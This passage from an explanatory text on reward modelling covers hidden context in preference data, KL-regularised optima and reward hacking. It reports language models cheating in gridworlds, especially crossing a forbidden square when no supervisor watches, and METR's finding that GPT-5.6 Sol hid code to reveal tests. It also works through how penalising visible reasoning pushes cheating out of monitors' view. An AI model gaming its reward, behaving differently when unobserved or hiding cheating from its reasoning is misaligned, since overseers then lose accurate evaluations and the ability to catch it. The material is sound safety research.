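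The categorical version can reproduce all the win rates among the three fertilisers exactly. It gives A the highest value with probability 0.6 and the lowest with probability 0.4, and gives B and C fixed values in between, with B above C. This also shows that A is the option that divides customers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In their first attempt, the models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment therefore tests the method on hidden context that they deliberately created, and does not measure how much the original dataset contains.

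They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model gave the harmful response the higher reward. The cautious versions score each response by the 1% quantile of its reward distribution, the value the reward falls below 1% of the time.

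| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

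The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the models that fitted distributions but used the mean did worse on jailbreaks than the single reward. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often helpful, so it does well on one criterion and badly on the other. This makes its distribution wide, which lowers its 1% quantile. The best model preferred the harmful response in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single reward, but was two percentage points less accurate. The version that fits normal distributions improved on the single reward by only about nine pairs. The experiment tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained on them.

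The researchers also measured how much of the variation in reward the visible text explained. In the version with normal distributions, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two kinds of data lowered the share in both versions, so the measure detects hidden context. But 0.53 was the share for the mixture in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, so a developer can't judge a dataset from a single value.

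### What the spread cannot show

A wide distribution shows that people's judgements of an option conflict, but not why. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a more flexible model predicts distributions with several peaks more often where raters disagree more, which suggests it can detect separate groups of raters. However, the same person may also judge similar cases differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured this for individual raters in a dataset about harmful content. Most were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually across raters, so there was no distinct group of unreliable raters for a developer to remove. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers another explanation, that some raters wanted to choose neither option but had to pick one.

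Comparisons between only two options don't show which one people disagree about. The formula for normal distributions contains only the sum of the two variances, so the disagreement could be about either fertiliser.

The spread also doesn't show how much each person stands to gain or lose. The comparisons determine the order of the values in the categorical fit for A, B and C, but not the distances between them, so B's mean can be above or below A's. Cautious scoring chooses B either way, even if the 60% gained 10 from the scent and the 40% lost 1, which would make A better on average by 5.6. At the 1% quantile, 2% of people can rule out an option by rating it very low. This may be a sensible rule for instructions on making weapons, but it is a poor one for choosing the length of a summary. In both cases the developer has decided whose objections count, which can't be determined from the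 data.

### Keeping the objectives separate

One alternative is to learn several rewards and put off combining them. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of conflicting groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. Among the fertilisers, this eliminates C, because everyone prefers B to it, but doesn't choose between A and B.

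Agnihotri uses thresholds to make that choice. His method for language models maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, and keeps the others above adjustable levels that the developer has to set, just as somebody has to set Alice's limit on spills. He describes the method as practical for models with billions of parameters.

Separate objectives are easier to learn if raters can report that the objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues let raters call two options incomparable or equally good. In their model, raters are more likely to state a clear preference as the differences on all the objectives add up in one direction, and more likely to answer "incomparable" as the differences diverge. Suppose one response is better by 2 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on harmlessness. With typical settings (a weight of 1 on divergence and a bonus of 0.5 for indifference), the model predicts the answer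 "incomparable" 82% of the time. For two identical responses, the most likely answer is "equally good". If raters had to pick a winner, both pairs would give a 50–50 split. However, the model represents conflicts within one person's judgement, not between people who each have a clear favourite.

### Inferring what kind of rater gave each answer

Another group of methods gives each rater a personal reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an approach from 2025 called low-rank reward modelling, in which everyone shares a small set of reward functions but each rater has different weights for them:

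reward for rater n = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + …

Estimating a few weights takes far fewer answers than fitting a complete reward model. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests this approach on comparisons of summaries, using 100 or 150 comparisons from each rater in the training set and only 50 from each new rater.

These methods need to know which answers came from the same person. If raters split 50–50 between two responses, they may all be indifferent and answering at random, or half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. One answer per rater can't distinguish these cases, but asking everyone twice can, because indifferent raters will repeat their answer only half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how common each type of rater is.

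Shirali and colleagues study what a developer could do with an answer from every type of rater on every pair. Suppose there are three equally common types. Two prefer A by 1.5 and the third prefers B by 4, so B is better on average. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, A still wins 55% of the pooled comparisons. Now take one answer from each type and keep only the cases where all three agree. They all choose A 1.2% of the time and B 3.3% of the time, so B wins by almost three to one. This works because the odds of agreeing on A rather than B depend only on the sum of the three differences in reward:

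e^(1.5 + 1.5 − 4) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

The method therefore recovers the average, but in this example it discards more than 95% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly on comparisons must ignore every case of disagreement to find the right policy. Developers can avoid discarding data by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but they then have to train and store more models.

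In their test with Llama-3-8B, each simulated rater preferred long, short or medium-length text. Using only unanimous answers raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For a policy trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The gains are modest for such rich data, partly because the pooled reward was already right in most cases. A harder test would include a group with much more at stake than the others, like the customers with allergies.

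### If the company records the context

The company could ask customers about allergies and add the answers to the data. If each robot serves one household, this solves the problem. The reward model can take the allergy as an input, so everyone gets their first choice, with 60% of households getting A and 40% getting B. Recording the criterion behind each comparison would also have helped in the chatbot experiment. The reward trained only on harmlessness data ranked just 3.7% of the harmful responses above the alternatives, and a developer could have combined it with a separate reward for helpfulness.

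However, the company has to know what to ask. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may interpret the same instructions differently, in which case no record shows which criterion each rater applied.

Recording the context also doesn't solve the problem when one choice has to serve everybody, such as the fertiliser for a shared garden or a chatbot's answer to someone it knows nothing about. The company now knows who is allergic, but error-free comparisons still don't show that these customers lose 10 while the others gain 1. The method of Shirali and colleagues can recover such differences only because raters make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It assumes that all raters are equally careful. A careful rater with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference may both choose the same option 73% of the time, and the method would treat their preferences as equally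 strong.

Even if the company knew everyone's rewards exactly, it would still have to decide what to do when they conflict. Alice and Bob's robot knew what both of them wanted, but their different discounting still caused a conflict. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several rules a developer could use, including equal weights, weights by population, consensus, helping whoever is worst off and letting each user choose. It argues that these rules reflect different priorities, and that in high-stakes settings predictive accuracy alone can't justify choosing one over another. Shirali and colleagues favour the average but call the choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In the shared garden, B comes out 3.4 ahead of A with equal weights. A company that counted each allergic customer's loss at less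 than 15% of its full size would choose A, and more comparisons of fertilisers couldn't show that its weights were wrong.

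## Language models rewarded for whole responses and task outcomes

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the prompt and all the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Each action adds its token to the state, so the state is a complete history. A developer who wants to score a whole response can give a reward of 0 for each token before the last, and the score as the reward for the last token. This reward is Markov, whatever the score depends on.

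Some of the earlier obstacles therefore disappear. If Alice wants a letter that apologises first and asks for a refund afterwards, the final state shows whether it does, and the developer needs no reward machine. The developer can also use the square root of some total as the score, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, as in the tree-shaped environments that Skalse and Abate set aside. This only works while the model can see all of its text, so the problem of memory returns if a system deletes old text to save space.

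### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often start from a reference model, π_ref, and subtract a penalty when the trained model π moves away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a positive number β. For a given prompt, training then aims to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where y runs over all possible responses. To find the best policy, define

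π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is 0 only if the two policies are the same, so π* is the only optimum.

The formula also works in reverse. Take any policy π that gives a positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference model can produce, and set

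r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Z is then 1, and π is the optimum. Suppose the reference model uses American spelling 80% of the time and British spelling 20% of the time, and the developer wants an even split. With β = 1, a reward of 0.92 for British spelling and −0.47 for American makes the even split the only optimum. Expected reward alone cannot make a policy that chooses at random the only optimum.

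Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this r the model's implicit reward in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and credit the result to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and others. Direct preference optimisation relies on this result. To write down the reward for a chosen policy, though, a developer must already know how likely that policy is to give each response, as with the ±1 recipe.

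A reward can also rank every response correctly and still have a poor optimum. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, and correct solutions receive 5β more reward than incorrect ones. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e⁵, or about 148, so the best policy still fails almost every time. Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment where a model had to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model produced no valid routes.

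### The same spelling in two conversations

Suppose Alice asks an assistant for a leaflet on Monday and a poster on Tuesday, in separate conversations. She accepts British or American spelling, but it must be the same in both. Write BA for a policy that uses British spelling on Monday and American on Tuesday, and so on. A reward that scores each response separately gives every policy a Monday part and a Tuesday part, so

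V(BB) + V(AA) = V(BA) + V(AB)

The same equation made the fertiliser task inexpressible, and it rules out this task for the same reason. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for each British response, BB gets 2, the two mixed policies get 1, and AA gets 0. Favouring one spelling gives the developer a consistent assistant, but a consistently American assistant then gets less reward than one that mixes the two spellings.

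The KL penalty does not help, because it is also a sum over conversations. And because it makes the optimum unique, no reward can make two or more policies, such as BB and AA, optimal at once.

The assistant could carry a note from Monday's conversation into Tuesday's, which would put the earlier choice into the state. Or the developer could grade the two responses as a pair. If the assistant uses British spelling with probability p on Monday and q on Tuesday, the chance of a match is

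pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This reaches 1 only when both probabilities are 1 or both are 0, so BB and AA are the only optimal policies. The grader has to see both conversations.

Variety across samples raises a similar difficulty. Suppose many customers ask the assistant to name a plant, and the company wants the answers spread over five good names. If all five earn the same reward, always suggesting the same one also maximises plain expected reward. With a KL penalty, equal rewards preserve the reference model's proportions, but small errors in the reward can distort them. If the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the names start out equally likely and the reward model overrates one by 0.3, that name's share rises from 20% to 83%.

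Here too the developer can grade pairs of samples. The chance that two samples differ is 1 minus the sum of the names' squared probabilities, which is highest, at 0.8, when all five names are equally likely. Grading pairs is unnecessary if one customer wants five different names in a single response, because the state then contains the complete list.

### When the visible reward leaves something out

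A model's response may not show whether its claims are true. For example, an agent can report that it tested Alice's watering program when it did not. A grader who reads only the report is in the same position as the evaluator with the software log, so training can produce deceptive inflation. An automatic test of the program is harder to game, but it is still a proxy that can omit something important, just as the navigation robot's reward omitted lava.

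*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small games that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of the games, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. The models received the grid as text and chose moves. The prompts identified the agent and listed the possible actions, but did not describe the goal, the rewards or the safety rules. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each game.

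| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

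In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square. The hidden reward always includes a punishment for crossing the square, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. All the models took the shortcut with or without the supervisor present. In Tomato Watering, an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered instead of watering them, and GPT-5-mini's scores suggest that it did so.

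A model can get a good hidden score by accident. In Safe Interruptibility, the hidden score measures whether the agent lets itself be switched off. The Qwen model scored well because it wrongly treated the interruption square as an object to collect and walked into it.

Because the prompts withheld the goal, some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This closed more than half of the gap to the Thinking model, which scored 48.4 without the instruction, so the missing goal explains much of the first result. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless conclude that the prompt was not the main problem, because the Instruct model still scored far below the Thinking model.

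The training experiments are better evidence about rewards. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the games. They used GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score better than the others. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward.

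In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, although its training stopped before it had fully converged. Since 40 is roughly the highest possible observed reward, the larger model can hardly have received many punishments. Its scores fit an agent that avoids the forbidden square when the supervisor is present and crosses it otherwise, so its hidden reward improved in a way that depended on supervision.

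In Boat Race, the trained models learned to step back and forth over one arrow to collect its reward repeatedly. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. The untrained Qwen model that completed laps earned an observed reward of 24.1, only slightly more than those two, and in training the models learned whichever behaviour they found first.

A correct reward did not guarantee good behaviour either. In Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Each step reduced the reward by 1 and drowning ended the episode, so drowning early scored better than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and came close to the maximum reward, but the others did not reliably do so.

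Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for randomness. The prompts delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A small bonus made no difference, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. The results show that a model can fail to learn the intended behaviour because it never tries that behaviour, even where the reward would have favoured it. These are small models in toy games, so the results do not show how often the same failures occur in commercial training.

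### How much one scoring rule can matter

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced the same question when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

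| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The attempts are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon.

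These tests were used to measure models, not to train them. If a developer used the same tests as a reward without checking for cheating, attempts that involved cheating would receive the full reward. Even the lowest estimate counts any cheating that METR missed as success.

### Scoring the result or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. Without discounting, the two can express the same rankings of whole responses. A developer can add up the step scores to get a score for the response, or spread a response's score over its steps by giving each step the change in a running estimate of that score and adding any remaining difference at the end.

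An outcome reward grades the final answer, while a process reward grades the steps. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, an outcome reward gives it full marks, but a process reward can deduct some. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that rewards for mathematical problems typically don't verify the intermediate steps, and that the tests used to reward code are always incomplete. A process reward can fill some of these gaps, but it also creates new ways to score without solving the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and every valid step earns 0.1, a model can earn 2 by writing twenty trivial but valid steps and never answering.

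Çağatan and Zhao tested a more limited change, replacing GRPO with GiGPO, which credits individual steps by comparing different actions taken from the same state. The results in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation hardly changed. GiGPO distributes the existing reward more precisely, but it adds no information about a safe path that none of the model's attempts has taken. A process reward with new information about the forbidden square might have worked better, but they did not test one.

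Partial credit can also slow training down. Shang and colleagues analyse policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a model in the direction that raises its expected reward. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit of answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the current average reward. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 79% of the time, half-right answers 20% of the time and right answers 1% of the time, and these earn 0, 0.5 and 1. V is then 0.11. The half-right answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078, almost nine times as fast as the right answer's, which rises at 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089. If half-right answers earn nothing, only the right answer's logit rises.

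Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Training with a reward that wrongly scores these answers low can therefore raise the true reward faster than training with the true reward itself. They advise against partial credit only when the model is noticeably more likely to give partly right answers than fully right ones. If the model never gives a fully right answer, partial credit may be the only feedback it gets.

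### Errors that grow with optimisation

Whether an error in the reward does harm also depends on how strongly the developer optimises the reward. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of using some exploit before training, and the reward model scores the exploit 1 higher than everything else. If the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, the best policy under that penalty uses the exploit about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time.

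Shang and colleagues prove that an error on sufficiently rare outputs has little effect over a given period of training. But the outputs must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the result gives little assurance about a rare exploit in a long training run. The proofs use simplified models that respond to a single prompt, though experiments on language models support the main ideas. Shang and colleagues also developed reward-model tests that give more weight to harmful errors. These tests usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

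A developer can also optimise a reward without training, by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did this in *From Curiosity to Caution* with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. As N grew, accuracy rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With more candidates, the highest-scoring response was more often an unusual one that the reward model had scored too highly.

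Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so they subtract a penalty based on the prediction error from the reward. This gave an accuracy of 81.1% at N = 512. Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward at all, gave 80.3%, so much of the improvement came from choosing typical responses. Outside mathematics, using the reward lowered accuracy. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy was 22.1% using only the prediction error, 11.0% using the combination, and 1.7% using only the reward.

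### Keeping the model's reasoning from the grader

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If we reduce the reward when a model writes that it is going to cheat on a test, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Suppose the reference model works honestly 90% of the time, cheats openly 9% and cheats without mentioning it 1%. Honest work earns 0.5 on average, cheating earns 1, and β is 0.2. The table shows the best policy under the KL penalty, with and without a deduction of 1 for reasoning that mentions cheating.

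| | Honest | Cheats openly | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| Deduction for mentioning cheating | 87% | 1% | 12% |

The deduction reduces cheating from 58% to 13%, but it doubles the cheating that doesn't show in the model's reasoning. Without the deduction, someone who monitors the reasoning could catch about nine in ten cases of cheating, but with it they could catch only about one in twenty.

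In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers who follow this advice deliberately hide part of the trajectory from the grader so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. The grader still has to recognise cheating from the model's actions.

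Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought is not always easy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of cases where graders had access to the chain of thought during the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, and adds that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

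OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and measures how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Outsiders are due to check part of this. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

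### Does the model pursue its reward?

The formula for the best policy describes which behaviour scores highest, but it does not show that a trained model is trying to score highly. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people often confuse the two. In the policy gradient methods he discusses, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may learn that the button causes these changes, but that gives it no reason to press the button itself.

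Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that seek reward, because training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care about nothing else. In his view, theorems that guarantee an optimal policy do not show otherwise, because they assume that the agent explores far more than any real agent would. The trained models in Boat Race are a small example of limited exploration, since they never tried a full lap.

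Turner concludes that developers should treat reward as a way to shape a model and stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. He allows that agents may come to value reward to some degree, and says he had not yet analysed language models that undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that models are not by definition reward-seeking, but considers various kinds of reward-seeking very likely. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which learned to circumvent the tests for its code.

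Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason reward-seeking might emerge. Training on many kinds of task strengthens a separate habit for each one, but "get a high score" is a single, simple goal that works in all of them. Turner had acknowledged this possibility for agents trained on a broad range of tasks. Redwood Research adds that other motives, such as a desire to be deployed, would do equally well in training. It also distinguishes an agent that cares about the reward for the whole episode from one that cares only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same at every step, so the two agents behave identically.

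This reply makes reward-seeking plausible, but it does not show that current models seek reward. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating could come from a general aim of scoring well or from habits that earlier training happened to reward. The implicit reward is not evidence of reward-seeking either, because every language model has one relative to a reference model, whatever its motives.

To tell these explanations apart, developers need situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. Redwood Research suggests giving a model real control over its own training in an isolated system, truthfully telling it that it has this control, and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about the current episode's reward should do so, while Turner's robot would have no reason to. But the model may not believe the offer, and if developers train it to refuse, it may only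 learn to distrust such offers. Redwood Research also suggests keeping a high-quality measure of performance out of training and using it only to check the trained model, as Çağatan and Zhao did with the hidden reward. This check can show that a model exploits its reward, but not why it does so.
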